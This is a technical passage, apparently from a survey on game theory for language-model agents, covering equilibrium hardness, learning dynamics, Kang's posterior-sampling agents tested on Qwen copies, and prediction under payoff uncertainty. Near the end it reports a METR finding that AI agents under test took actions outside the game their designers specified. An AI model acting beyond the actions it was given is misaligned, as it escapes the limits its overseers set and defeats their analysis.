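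As a result, checking an approximate equilibrium is no longer easy. Jia and Rinard show that it can be both NP-hard and coNP-hard, and that in some versions of the model no algorithm can do it. In the proof, they choose the simplification so that every table that encodes a solution to a logical formula looks the same to the weaker agent. A verifier then has to know whether the formula has a solution to know whether the stronger agent might see one of those tables. Zero-sum games are also no longer easier than other games.

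The simplifications in the proof are contrived, and the theorem does not establish that ordinary rounding causes the same problem. Jia and Rinard also show that for any ε there is an ε-equilibrium with a compact description. It consists of a short list of special cases, with at most one more case than the weaker agent has actions, and a rule for everything else. Someone would still have to find that description, but if a trustworthy source supplied it and the optimisation problem inside the rule were tractable, the agents could follow it efficiently.

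## Whether learning agents reach an equilibrium

Economists often answer the hardness results by saying that nobody has to compute an equilibrium, because players who meet repeatedly learn from experience. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, sum up this defence as "the players will eventually get there". The defence replaces a question about computation with one about learning dynamics, the rules by which agents change their strategies in response to past play. It is correct for correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, but researchers have spent more than seventy years looking for a simple rule that reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game, and they have not found one.

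### What vanishing regret guarantees

Multiplicative weights is a simple rule that makes an agent's regret vanish. The agent first gives each of its n actions a weight of 1. In each round, it picks an action with probability proportional to its weight. It then multiplies the weight of every action by e^(ηu), where u is what that action would have earned in that round and η is a small learning rate.

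Let W be the total weight and ūₜ the agent's expected payoff in round t. Because payoffs lie between 0 and 1, round t multiplies W by at most e^(ηūₜ + η²/8). After T rounds, W is also at least as large as the weight of any single action x′. So

e^(η Σ u(x′, yₜ)) ≤ W ≤ n · e^(η Σ ūₜ + Tη²/8).

Taking logarithms and dividing by ηT shows that regret is at most (ln n)/(ηT) + η/8. The best choice of η makes this √(ln n / (2T)), so an agent with 1,000 actions needs about 1,400 rounds to bring its expected regret to 0.05. The bound holds whatever the other agents do, but the agent must know what its unused actions would have earned.

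As the first section explained, the log of play is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium when every agent has low regret, and an approximate correlated equilibrium when every agent has low swap regret. Average play therefore approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria as every agent's regret goes to zero. An agent can also drive its swap regret to zero by running a separate copy of multiplicative weights for each action, with each copy learning what to play in place of that action.

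In the two-agent game from the first section, let a, b, c and d be the shares of rounds in which the agents play CC, CD, DC and DD. Agent 1 has no regret if 0.20b ≤ 0.02a (always defecting would not have scored higher) and 0.02c ≤ 0.20d (nor would always cooperating). Agent 2's conditions are the same with b and c exchanged. Together, the four conditions imply that b + c is at most 20/121, so one agent defects while the other cooperates in no more than 17% of rounds. An analyst can guarantee this without knowing how the agents learn. But the guarantee allows any share of mutual defection from zero to 100%, and it does not identify which rounds will go wrong.

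The guarantee also weakens quickly as regret rises above zero. Cooperating with a cooperator is worth only 0.02 more than defecting, so a regret of 0.05 permits mismatches in up to 58% of rounds. A regret of 0.001 lowers that limit to 17.4%, but multiplicative weights takes about 350,000 rounds to guarantee a regret that low.

In two-player zero-sum games, vanishing regret brings the agents' average strategies to a Nash equilibrium. If each agent's regret is at most r, those averages form a 2r-equilibrium. The strategies the agents use in a given round may still be far from equilibrium. In matching pennies, two agents that use multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate spiral away from even odds until each plays heads or tails almost with certainty for long stretches, while their averages stay close to one half. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues,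 2022) reviews a series of results showing that the averages can converge while the strategies themselves diverge, cycle or behave chaotically. With some newer algorithms, such as optimistic mirror descent, the strategies themselves also converge in zero-sum games.

### Agents that know only their own payoffs

A learning dynamic is uncoupled if each agent's adjustments depend on its own payoffs and the others' observed actions, but not on the others' payoffs. This is the natural assumption for agents with different owners. In 2003, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled dynamic in continuous time reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game, even if we consider only games with a single Nash equilibrium.

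Learning agents can fail to reach an equilibrium even when their choices can be random. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) describes a theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) and Jaggard and colleagues (2014) about simple dynamics, in which an agent's next choice, possibly random, depends only on its own payoffs and the current joint action. The theorem shows that no such dynamic makes play settle with certainty at a pure equilibrium (one without randomisation) in every game that has one.

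A small table shows why. The first number in each cell is agent 1's payoff.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is Bottom-Right. In every other cell, exactly one agent could gain by switching. At Top-Right, for example, agent 2 would rather play Centre, while agent 1 already has its highest payoff. If agent 2 had different payoffs, Top-Right could be the only pure equilibrium, and a rule that always settles would have to keep agent 1 at Top. Agent 1 does not know agent 2's payoffs, so the rule must keep it at Top here too. By the same reasoning, whichever agent has nothing to gain by switching stays where it is.

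Play can enter Bottom-Right from another cell in the right-hand column only if agent 1 moves, and from another cell in the bottom row only if agent 2 moves. In both cases, the agent that would have to move gains nothing by doing so. Both agents would have to move at once to reach Bottom-Right from any of the remaining four cells. Play that starts outside the equilibrium therefore never reaches it. The ties in this table shorten the argument, but the theorem also covers games without ties and games with many players, because a larger game can contain a similar trap.

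Agents can avoid this failure to converge with a more elaborate learning rule. Milionis and colleagues note that Hart and Mas-Colell also found an uncoupled random dynamic that almost certainly converges to approximate equilibria. The agents in effect search by trial and error, and the remaining difficulty is how long the search takes.

In 2017, Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein proved lower bounds on how much information agents must exchange to find an approximate equilibrium when each knows only its own payoffs. The bounds apply to every uncoupled learning rule, because agents that learn from each other's actions are using those actions as messages. For two agents with n actions each and some small fixed ε, the number of bits grows like a power of n. For n agents with two actions each, it grows exponentially with n, even if a small fraction of the agents are allowed to be far from their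 best responses. Unlike the hardness results in the previous section, these bounds don't depend on an unproved assumption about PPAD. Low regret is much easier to reach in large groups, since the number of rounds that multiplicative weights needs does not depend on how many other agents there are.

### A game that defeats every continuous rule

Knowing each other's payoffs and being free to coordinate their adjustments in any way is still not always enough for agents to reach an equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues proved this in a theorem published in final form in 2023. The theorem assumes only that the dynamic is continuous, deterministic and memoryless, so that the agents' current mixed strategies alone determine how those strategies change next.

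The proof uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors with three actions for each player. The game's Nash equilibria form a closed, six-sided loop inside the four-dimensional space of strategy profiles. If play from every starting point led to the loop, and the loop formed a single attractor, the loop and the space would have the same basic shape. But the loop has a hole in the middle and the space is solid, so play from some starting points never reaches the loop. Similarly, if water flows across a disc to its rim, the flow must divide somewhere in the middle, and the water at that point never reaches the rim.

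Milionis and colleagues count a dynamic as arriving at equilibrium only if its chain recurrent profiles are exactly the Nash equilibria. A profile is chain recurrent if the dynamic can return to it with the help of arbitrarily small nudges along the way. The requirement therefore excludes cycles as well as resting points that are not equilibria.

They also prove a version for approximate equilibria. For ε up to about 0.09, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, there are games in which no dynamic converges in this sense to the ε-equilibria. For smaller values such as 0.03, this also holds for every game whose payoffs are close enough to those of the original game, so a small error in the payoffs would not remove the problem.

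This is less damaging than it sounds. The approximate version requires the chain recurrent profiles to be exactly the set of all ε-equilibria. A dynamic that takes every starting point to one exact equilibrium fails that test because it moves the agents away from the other approximate equilibria, yet it would be very useful for predicting their behaviour. Milionis and colleagues describe such a dynamic for almost every game. In it, the agents move straight towards one chosen equilibrium, at a speed proportional to the total they could still gain by deviating.

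### Rules that work but are hard to follow

Biggar and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2023 theorem, explain why its main version depends on an unusual game and a strict definition of convergence.

The game is degenerate, which for two players means that some mixed strategy using k actions has more than k pure best responses. Degeneracy requires a numerical coincidence in the payoffs, and almost any small change to them removes it. A non-degenerate game has an odd number of isolated equilibria, so its equilibria cannot form a loop.

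The definition requires uniform convergence, in which a quantity called a Lyapunov function falls steadily until the agents reach an equilibrium. The 2023 theorem also requires this function to have the same value at all equilibria that are connected to one another, so the dynamic may not favour one point on the loop over the rest. Without this requirement, the agents could pick one equilibrium on the loop and reach it from any starting point, with their remaining distance to it as the Lyapunov function.

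Biggar and colleagues argue that the obstacle to reaching equilibrium in ordinary games is instead computational. They examine two families of dynamics that converge in every non-degenerate game.

In the straight-line dynamic, the agents choose one equilibrium and move directly towards it from wherever they are. The other construction orders the equilibria along a line and divides the space of strategies with walls perpendicular to that line, one through every second equilibrium. On a wall, the agents move towards the equilibrium in it, and between walls they move towards the equilibrium that lies there. Near a wall, the two motions blend so that the direction changes continuously.

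Neither is a plausible model of learning, since the agents have to know the equilibria before they start. Biggar and colleagues describe this defect as a lack of local tractability. A dynamic is locally tractable if the agents can compute their next step efficiently from any strategy profile. This is a modest requirement, because the number of steps may still be exponential.

Agents cannot compute a step of the straight-line dynamic efficiently, assuming that PPAD problems are hard. One step reveals a line that passes through an equilibrium. In a two-player game, a single number λ describes each point on that line, and the equilibrium conditions become quadratic inequalities in λ. A computer can solve these efficiently by finding the roots, sorting them and checking the intervals between them. An efficient way to compute a step would therefore give an efficient way to find an equilibrium,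 which is a PPAD-hard problem.

One step of the dynamic with walls is enough to test whether a game has more than one equilibrium, which is NP-hard to decide. The test computes a step from a random profile and searches for an equilibrium along the line in that step's direction. If the game has only one equilibrium, there are no walls and the line leads straight to it. If the game has several, the blending bends the motion and the line almost certainly misses them all. If steps could be computed efficiently, every problem in NP would therefore have a fast randomised algorithm.

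Biggar and colleagues also give a result that does not depend on how the dynamic works. Suppose that agents could efficiently compute both the next step of a convergent dynamic and a Lyapunov function for it. Finding a Nash equilibrium would then belong to PLS, the class of step-by-step improvement problems from the previous section, as well as to PPAD. Every PPAD problem would then also be in PLS, which most complexity theorists doubt.

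Their Impossibility Conjecture, which would cover every case, is that if some locally tractable dynamic converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, then P = PPAD. They find it very plausible, mainly because so many people have looked for such a dynamic without success. But they also show that a proof may be far off, because a dynamic whose steps are easy to compute could take exponentially many of them. Its existence would therefore not directly contradict the hardness of computing equilibria.

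Their argument about the difficulty of a proof is framed as a contest between a prover and an adversary. The prover may ask for the next step of a supposedly convergent dynamic at a limited number of profiles, and must then name an approximate equilibrium. The adversary answers with tiny steps of a standard rule, in which each agent shifts probability towards actions that earn more than its average payoff. The prover could have computed these answers alone. The adversary then reveals a dynamic that converges and agrees with every answer. It matches the answers within tiny regions around the queried profiles and jumps to an equilibrium from everywhere else. A proof of the conjecture will probably have to examine the internal workings of a dynamic, which proofs in this line of work have so far treated as a black box.

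So no known rule is both easy to follow and certain to reach a Nash equilibrium, but nobody has proved that such a rule cannot exist. The theorem and the conjecture do not cover agents that randomise their adjustments or remember earlier rounds, and most language-model agents do both.

### Predicting where learning goes instead

Biggar and colleagues conclude that game theory should consider replacing the Nash equilibrium. They suggest starting from the replicator dynamic, which is multiplicative weights with very small steps. If xₐ is the probability of action a, u(a) its expected payoff and ū the agent's average payoff, then

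rate of change of xₐ = xₐ (u(a) − ū).

As agents learn, actions that do better than average become more common. An attractor is a set of strategy profiles that all nearby profiles move towards. It may be a single point, a cycle or something more complicated. One proposal defines the "meaning" of a game as a map from beliefs about where the agents start to the probability that they end up at each attractor.

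In the two-agent game, the attractors are both agents cooperating and both defecting. The mixed equilibrium is not an attractor, since a slight push sends the agents away from it. Solving the equation exactly shows that if the initial probabilities p and q of cooperating are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, about 2.5% of starting points lead to cooperation and the rest lead to defection. These proportions can't be read from a list of the three equilibria, and picking the equilibrium with the highest total payoff would give the wrong prediction almost every time. But the result depends on the assumed starting points. If both agents begin by cooperating at least 95% of the time, they always end up cooperating.

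In other games, the agents' behaviour can be chaotic. According to Milionis and colleagues, numerical studies suggest that chaos is typical in complicated games. Andrade and colleagues proved in 2021 that the replicator dynamic can reproduce the Lorenz system, an example of chaos from weather modelling, even with two agents. An analyst who knew a chaotic attractor could predict which region the agents would stay in, but not where they would be in a particular round far in the future. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras later showed that the replicator dynamic can simulate any computer program, so no general method can decide whether it will ever reach a given set of profiles, even with unlimited computing power.

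Biggar and colleagues conjecture that efficient algorithms can list a game's attractors and determine which one a given starting point leads to. They report progress on the first problem and an approximate solution to the second. Given the undecidability result, the second part of the conjecture can be true only if attractors are coarse enough that identifying the right one doesn't require answering the undecidable questions. The proposal also assumes that agents learn by the replicator dynamic, which an analyst would have to check for any real system.

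### Agents that form beliefs about each other

An agent with a memory could try to work out what strategies the others are following. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that this can lead to Nash equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game. Each player starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the strategies that the others might be using. After every round, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to its updated beliefs. The proof requires a "grain of truth", meaning that no player gives zero probability to something that can actually happen. The players' forecasts then become accurate, and because the players respond optimally to them, their play approaches an equilibrium.

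John Nachbar objected that the requirements can conflict. A player's prior has to allow for the strategy its opponent uses, and that strategy is a best response to the opponent's own prior. If learning and optimal play have to succeed after every conceivable history, the strategies players can learn to predict may not include any that are optimal for them. Thomas Norman replied in 2022 that learning and optimal play need to succeed only along the path that play actually takes. This removes the conflict in many games but not in all.

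*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) applies this line of work to language-model agents. These agents usually sample their outputs, so Kang doesn't assume that they choose the best action every time. In Kang's model, an agent draws one hypothesis about its opponent from its current beliefs and plays a best response to it, a rule called posterior-sampling best response (PS-BR).

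The loss from sampling is at most the probability that two independent draws from the agent's beliefs would differ. An agent that gives one hypothesis 90% and another 10% loses no more than 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18 compared with the best response to its full beliefs. As evidence accumulates and the beliefs concentrate, the loss shrinks to zero. Different hypotheses can survive forever without preventing this, as long as they lead to the same decisions from that point on.

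Kang's main theorem is that, for any ε, with probability 1, play eventually stays within ε of some ε-equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game. The measure of closeness gives most weight to the next few rounds.

The result extends to agents that do not know their payoffs in advance. Each agent sees everyone's actions but only its own payoffs, with random noise added. It keeps a finite list of payoff tables that might be its own, updates their probabilities, and samples a table along with a hypothesis about its opponent. If it puts probability α on hypotheses about its opponent that are wrong in ways that matter, and δ on payoff tables that are wrong in ways that matter, it loses at most 2α + 4δ. The agent only has to learn the payoff entries that affect its decisions. This setting is closer to deployment than that of most results on learning, because the agents do not have to be given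 their payoff tables.

### How far the assumptions reach

The theorem would be a strong argument for equilibrium prediction if deployed agents met its conditions. Several are hard to meet.

The most demanding assumption is the grain of truth. In the version for PS-BR, each agent has a finite list of strategies that its opponent might be using, and the true one must be on it. Because the opponent is also learning, Kang treats a learner as a single fixed strategy that maps every possible history to a choice of action. This is legitimate, but the list must then contain the opponent's entire learning procedure, including its prior, its own list and its way of sampling. Two companies that build agents independently have no obvious reason to have listed each other's procedures, which brings back much of Nachbar's objection.

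Monitoring has to be perfect, meaning that every agent sees every action, but agents in a market negotiate in private, where competitors can't see their offers.

Kang also excludes the games in which Norman found that the conflict persists. A game is excluded if every player can secure a higher payoff when the others try to minimise it than it can get by committing to a single action to which the others then choose their best responses. In matching pennies, a player can secure 1/2 by randomising but gets 0 if its opponent knows what it will show, so the theorem does not apply. The two-agent game is allowed, because a player that commits to C gets 0.60 and can otherwise secure only 0.30.

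Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem puts no limit on how long the agents take to reach equilibrium, and the equilibrium they reach is an equilibrium of the repeated game. A repeated game usually has a vast number of equilibria when the agents are patient. In the two-agent game, they include defecting forever and cooperating until someone defects.

### Two copies of Qwen

Kang tested the theory by having two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, play each other in five repeated games. One was a prisoner's dilemma, and another was Battle of the Sexes, in which the players want to coordinate but prefer different options. The other three modelled stylised interactions between sellers who run promotions, between a helper and a recipient who may shirk, and between a buyer and a seller who may pass off low quality as high. Each run lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued with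 probability 0.75 after each round. Kang ran every condition 20 times and scored rounds 190 to 200.

The copies chose their actions in one of three ways. In the base condition, they answered with their reasoning switched off. In the second, they used social chain-of-thought (SCoT) prompting, predicting the opponent's next move and then responding to it. In the third, PS-BR, each copy picked a label for the opponent's strategy from a list, and a program simulated possible replies and selected the best.

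Kang first counted a round as a success if the joint action fitted either an equilibrium of the single round or a particular cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game. This test is lenient, since in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both mutual defection and mutual cooperation pass. When the copies knew their payoffs, every method scored 100% in every game, except that the base condition scored 0% in the game about quality.

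Kang then described one cooperative plan in the prompt, told the copies that their opponent might well follow it, and counted only rounds that matched the plan. PS-BR scored between 99.5% and 100%, while the other two methods scored 0% in all five games.

In the last experiment, the copies had to learn their payoffs from noisy observations. The table gives the percentage of successful rounds on both measures.

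| Game | Any equilibrium: base | SCoT | PS-BR | Cooperative plan: base | SCoT | PS-BR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 78.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 15.0 | 72.7 |
| Promotions | 100 | 70.9 | 100 | 0 | 3.6 | 75.9 |
| Helper and recipient | 69.1 | 60.0 | 90.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 79.1 |
| Hidden quality | 94.5 | 100 | 100 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 75.0 |

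In the prisoner's dilemma, the base copies always matched an equilibrium and never matched the cooperative plan, so they were presumably defecting together. An evaluator who checked only whether these agents had reached an equilibrium would have given them a perfect score.

Kang's results support a narrower claim than the one Kang makes, which is that off-the-shelf reasoning agents can reach stable play without special training. The successful agent was a language model inside a program that compared strategies for it, and the base model's reasoning was switched off, so the experiments don't show what the model would do if it reasoned freely. The experiments also built in much of what the theorem assumes. Both players were copies of one model, they saw every action, and the list of possible payoff tables always included the true one. Most importantly, the prompt specified the equilibrium.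 The scores of 73% to 79% therefore measure how well the agents followed a given plan while learning their payoffs. Agents from different developers would first have to settle on the same plan, and Kang did not test that.

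## What an equilibrium prediction is worth when the game is only partly known

In Kang's experiments, the agents' list of possible payoff tables always included the true one, but an analyst studying deployed agents can't assume this. At best, the analyst can estimate each payoff and bound the error, perhaps from repeated simulation or the agents' past behaviour. An equilibrium of the estimated game still bounds what each agent could gain by deviating, but it may predict the agents' behaviour poorly.

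### From payoff error to a bound on incentives

Write û for the estimated payoffs and u for the true ones, and suppose that they differ by at most ε in every cell of the table. An expected payoff is an average of cells, so it is also off by at most ε. As the section on computation noted, an equilibrium of the estimated game is then a 2ε-equilibrium of the true one. For an agent that plays x at that equilibrium while the others play y,

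u(x′, y) ≤ û(x′, y) + ε ≤ û(x, y) + ε ≤ u(x, y) + 2ε.

The middle step is the equilibrium condition. The bound does not depend on the number of agents or actions. If x beats every alternative by at least m in the estimated game, the same calculation lowers the bound to 2ε − m.

Suppose that every payoff in the two-agent game could be off by up to 0.05. Both agents playing C is an equilibrium of the estimated game, so it is a 0.10-equilibrium of the true one. The margin of 0.02 lowers the bound to 0.08, because at worst an agent really gets 0.55 from mutual cooperation and 0.63 from defecting alone.

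In that worst case, mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Defection also yields at least 0.10 more than cooperation against a defector, so defection is better whatever the other agent does, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The certificate "no agent can gain more than 0.10 by deviating from mutual cooperation" is still true, but both agents have a reason to deviate. Mutual cooperation is sure to remain an equilibrium only if ε is at most 0.01, whereas mutual defection has a margin of 0.20 and remains an equilibrium for any ε up to 0.10.

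*Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (Balcan and Braverman, 2018) shows that if each estimated payoff in a two-player game is within ε of the true one, the profiles that could be the true equilibrium are exactly the *well-supported* 2ε-equilibria of the estimated game. In these profiles, every action that an agent ever uses earns within 2ε of its best action. An ordinary 2ε-equilibrium limits only an agent's average gain from deviating, so an agent may occasionally use a terrible action. Without further information, the analyst cannot rule out any well-supported 2ε-equilibrium, because changing the payoffs by at most ε is enough to make all the actions in use tie for best.

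With a payoff error of 0.05, the two-agent game has many approximate equilibria. An agent can cooperate only if cooperating earns at most 0.10 less than defecting, which requires the other agent to cooperate with probability at least 5/11. Defecting never earns more than 0.10 less than cooperating, so it is always allowed. So either both agents defect, or each cooperates with some probability between 5/11 and 1. For example, agent 1 could always cooperate while agent 2 defects with probability 6/11. With exact payoffs there were only three equilibria, but now the prediction excludes little more than an agent that cooperates with a partner who defects more than 6/11 of the time.

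### When small errors move equilibria only a little

Some games are less sensitive to payoff errors. Balcan and Braverman call a game (ε, Δ)-stable if, when every payoff changes by at most ε, every equilibrium of the changed game is within Δ of an original one. The distance between two profiles is the most probability that either agent must move between actions to get from one profile to the other. In the two-agent game, an error of 0.01 can move an equilibrium by 0.09, and an error of 0.05 can move one by 0.45, which is too much for a useful forecast.

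Stability guarantees that each equilibrium of the true game lies near one on the analyst's list, but some equilibria on the list may have no counterpart in the true game. Stability also does not help the analyst choose among them. In one of Balcan and Braverman's examples, two players can each stay home for a payoff of 1/2 or go to one of several meeting places, which gives a payoff of 1 if the other player goes there too and 0 otherwise. This game is very stable, because small payoff errors move the equilibria by at most four times the error. But with ten meeting places it has 66 equilibria, and an analyst who knew the payoffs perfectly still could not tell where the players would be.

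Stability makes equilibria easier to compute. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's sampling method finds an ε-equilibrium in time with an exponent on the order of (log n)/ε². For stable games without too many equilibria, Balcan and Braverman's algorithm multiplies that exponent by about Δ² log(1 + 1/Δ), which is less than 0.01 when Δ is 0.05.

In a stable game, a computer needs to search only small sets of actions for an equilibrium, because the equilibria concentrate on few actions. If an equilibrium strategy spread a substantial share of its probability thinly over many actions, randomly reshuffling that share would barely change anyone's incentives. The result could be a well-supported approximate equilibrium far from every exact one, which stability rules out. The reduction in computation is mainly theoretical, since the proof involves a constant of 3,136 that the formula leaves out.

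More usefully for prediction, the search works with only estimated payoffs, if they are accurate enough, and finds a profile within Δ of an exact equilibrium of the true game. An approximate equilibrium need not, in general, be that close to an exact one.

Weaker stability does not bring the same benefit. Balcan and Braverman take an arbitrary game, compress its payoff differences, and give each player one extra action that attracts most of the probability. All approximate equilibria of the enlarged game lie fairly close together, but the small probability left on the original actions still encodes an approximate equilibrium of the original game. Once Δ is around ε^(1/4), finding an ε-equilibrium is as hard as finding one with error around ε^(1/4) in an arbitrary game. An analyst would also want to know in advance how stable a game is, but Balcan and Braverman give an algorithm for estimating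 this only for constant-sum games, in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same number.

### Solution concepts built for ignorance

Game theorists have defined several kinds of equilibrium for games with uncertain payoffs. Most of these equilibria model agents that are uncertain about the payoffs. But the agents may know their payoffs when the analyst does not, and an equilibrium concept that suits one situation may give wrong predictions in the other.

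| Concept | What the analyst must know | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian equilibrium | The probability of each payoff table, and what each agent privately knows | No agent can raise its expected payoff by deviating |
| Robust-optimization equilibrium | The set of payoff tables that each agent considers possible | No agent can raise its worst-case payoff by deviating |
| Value interval, for two-player zero-sum games that move through states | Bounds on the payoffs, and the exact chances of moving between states | What each side can secure lies within the interval |
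| Safe equilibrium | The payoffs, and the probability that each opponent is hostile | Each agent's non-hostile play is a best response to a partly hostile opponent |
| Ex post equilibrium | Bounds on the payoffs | No agent can gain by deviating under any table within the bounds |
| Dominant strategy | Which of one agent's actions is best against everything the others could do | That agent cannot gain by doing anything else |
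| Maximin strategy | Bounds on one agent's own payoffs | That agent gets at least a certain amount, whatever the others do |

In the Bayesian games that John Harsanyi introduced in the 1960s, the agents share a probability distribution over payoff tables, and each maximises its expected payoff. *Distributionally Robust Games with Risk-Averse Players* (Loizou, 2016) considers the case in which no agent has private information. Each agent's expected payoff then equals its payoff in the averaged table, so the agents can play the averaged game. If the errors in the two-agent game average to zero, mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium.

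Private information can change this. Suppose each agent knows what it would get by defecting against a cooperator, while the other agent knows only that this number is equally likely to be anything from 0.53 to 0.63. The average is still 0.58, but 30% of agents would get more than 0.60, and they defect whatever they expect the other agent to do. No agent can then be more than 70% sure that the other will cooperate. At 70%, cooperating earns 0.45 on average, while defecting earns 0.461 even for an agent whose number is only 0.53. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium. An analyst who had the right distribution but did not know that each agent could see its own number would have wrongly kept mutual cooperation on the list of equilibria.

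**Robust-optimization equilibrium.** In 2006, Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas dropped the probabilities. Each agent knows only a set of possible payoff tables and maximises its worst-case payoff:

x maximises min over tables u in the set of u(x, y).

If every payoff in the two-agent game could independently be 0.05 too high or too low, the worst case lowers every payoff by 0.05 and leaves the equilibria unchanged. If the agents are unsure only about the payoff from mutual cooperation, its worst case is 0.55, which is less than the certain 0.58 from defecting, so they defect. The prediction therefore depends on which payoffs the agents are unsure about as well as on how unsure they are.

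*Insights on the Theory of Robust Games* (Crespi, Radi and Rocca, 2020) proves that every robust-optimization equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium of the game without uncertainty. Here ε measures how much an agent loses by being cautious instead of acting on the actual payoffs, while the others keep their strategies. The paper also proves that any ε-equilibrium can be a robust-optimization equilibrium if the agents have suitable uncertainty. Robust-optimization equilibrium is therefore a weak basis for forecasts unless the analyst knows what the agents are unsure about. In the paper's model of two competing firms, the only equilibrium without uncertainty has both firms producing equal amounts, but the robust version can have several equilibria, some with unequal amounts.

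Loizou's model covers agents that know a set of possible distributions and may dislike risk. It includes ordinary, Bayesian and robust games as special cases, but an analyst would also need to know each agent's attitude to risk.

**Value intervals.** A stochastic game moves through a series of states, and the agents' actions affect both their payoffs and the next state. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that a two-player zero-sum stochastic game has a single value if the players discount future payoffs. This value is the most that one player can guarantee itself and the least that the other can hold it to. *Finding Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Guo, Curmei and colleagues, 2020) shows that if the payoffs in each state lie within known bounds, the value lies in an interval that a computer can find by dynamic programming, which calculates what each state is worth from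 the worth of the states that can follow it.

Small errors can accumulate over a long game. If each round's payoff is off by at most ε and each round counts γ times as much as the one before, the value can be off by as much as

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.5, where the total can range from 0 to 10. The interval bounds what each side can secure but does not predict the moves. It holds only if the analyst knows exactly how actions change the state, which may be harder to establish than the payoffs.

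*Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) models an opponent as hostile with probability h and rational otherwise. A hostile opponent minimises the agent's payoff, even if that lowers its own payoff. A safe equilibrium always exists, but finding one is PPAD-hard when h is fixed below 1.

Ganzfried's example is Chicken, in which two drivers approach a single-lane bridge. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, it gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, each gets −10. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 0.9. Now suppose that, with probability h, the opponent is hostile and never swerves. If h is below 0.1, a rational opponent can swerve more often to keep the overall probability at 0.9, so the first driver's strategy need not change. If h is above 0.1, the overall probability is below 0.9 even if a rational opponent always swerves, so the first driver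 should always swerve.

By the same reasoning, agent 1 can cooperate in a safe equilibrium of the two-agent game only if the probability h that agent 2 is hostile is at most 1/11, or about 9%. Ganzfried points out that an opponent that seems irrational may just have estimated the payoffs differently or computed a different equilibrium. Safe equilibrium is therefore relevant to agents from different developers, although its worst-case assumption is harsh for an opponent whose payoff table is only slightly different. Safe equilibrium also doesn't protect an agent from a low payoff, since an agent that cooperates because h is 5% still gets 0.10 if the other agent defects.

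### Claims that need little payoff knowledge

An analyst can avoid some of these demands by making a more modest claim.

An ex post equilibrium is a profile that remains an equilibrium under every payoff table the analyst considers possible. In the two-agent game with errors of up to 0.05, mutual defection is an ex post equilibrium but mutual cooperation is not. Each agent gets at least 0.25 when both defect, and an agent that switched to cooperating would get at most 0.15. The prediction doesn't depend on what the agents know, because learning the true payoffs would give neither of them a reason to switch. The concept therefore suits an outside analyst who knows less than the agents.

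However, many games have no ex post equilibrium. An agent randomises at equilibrium only when its actions are equally good, and changing a single payoff usually breaks the tie. Matching pennies therefore has no ex post equilibrium if each payoff can vary independently. In a zero-sum polymatrix game, each agent plays a separate two-player game with each of its neighbours in a network, using the same strategy in all of them, and all the agents' payoffs add up to zero. Guo and colleagues show that a linear program finds an ex post equilibrium of such a game if one exists.

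Identifying a dominant strategy requires even less information, since it depends only on one agent's payoffs. It also lets us predict behaviour without assuming anything about what that agent believes. If each estimated payoff is within ε of the true one, an action is certain to be dominant when its estimated payoff exceeds that of every alternative by more than 2ε, whatever the other agents do.

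A platform may be able to create a dominant strategy where none exists. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* describes a result by Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz in which promised payments make an equilibrium dominant, although the platform never has to pay them. In the two-agent game, promising slightly more than 0.20 to any lone cooperator would make C dominant if the payoffs were exact. If each payoff could be off by 0.05, the platform could promise 0.31 and fine a lone defector 0.09. C would then be better by at least 0.01 in every case, and no money would change hands while both agents cooperated. The platform must be able to tell who defected, and the agents must value the money as the calculation assumes.

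The maximin strategy gives an owner a guarantee that does not depend on the other agents' payoffs or reasoning. In the two-agent game, an agent that always defects gets at least 0.30, or 0.25 after allowing for errors of 0.05, but it gives up the chance to get 0.60 from mutual cooperation. The guarantee covers only the agent's own payoff, so a regulator cannot use it to judge how the agents affect third parties.

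### When the rules are wrong

All these claims assume that the analyst has the rules right, including which actions are available and what each agent can observe. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that in July AI agents under test had taken actions outside the game their designers had specified. A bound on payoff errors doesn't cover such actions, because the payoff table has no entry for an action the analyst left out.

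*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how much one change to the rules can matter. Suppose a lone defector in the two-agent game gets 0.80 instead of 0.58. The game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defection is better by 0.20 whatever the other agent does. The only equilibrium is mutual defection, and payoff errors below 0.10 would not change that.

Now suppose each owner submits a program that can read the other program's text before it acts. Both owners submit this one: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each owner gets 0.60. If one owner submits anything else, the other owner's program defects, and the owner who deviated gets at most 0.30. Neither owner can gain by changing programs, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the new game, with a margin of 0.30. An analyst who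 didn't know that the agents could read each other's code would have predicted defection with great confidence.

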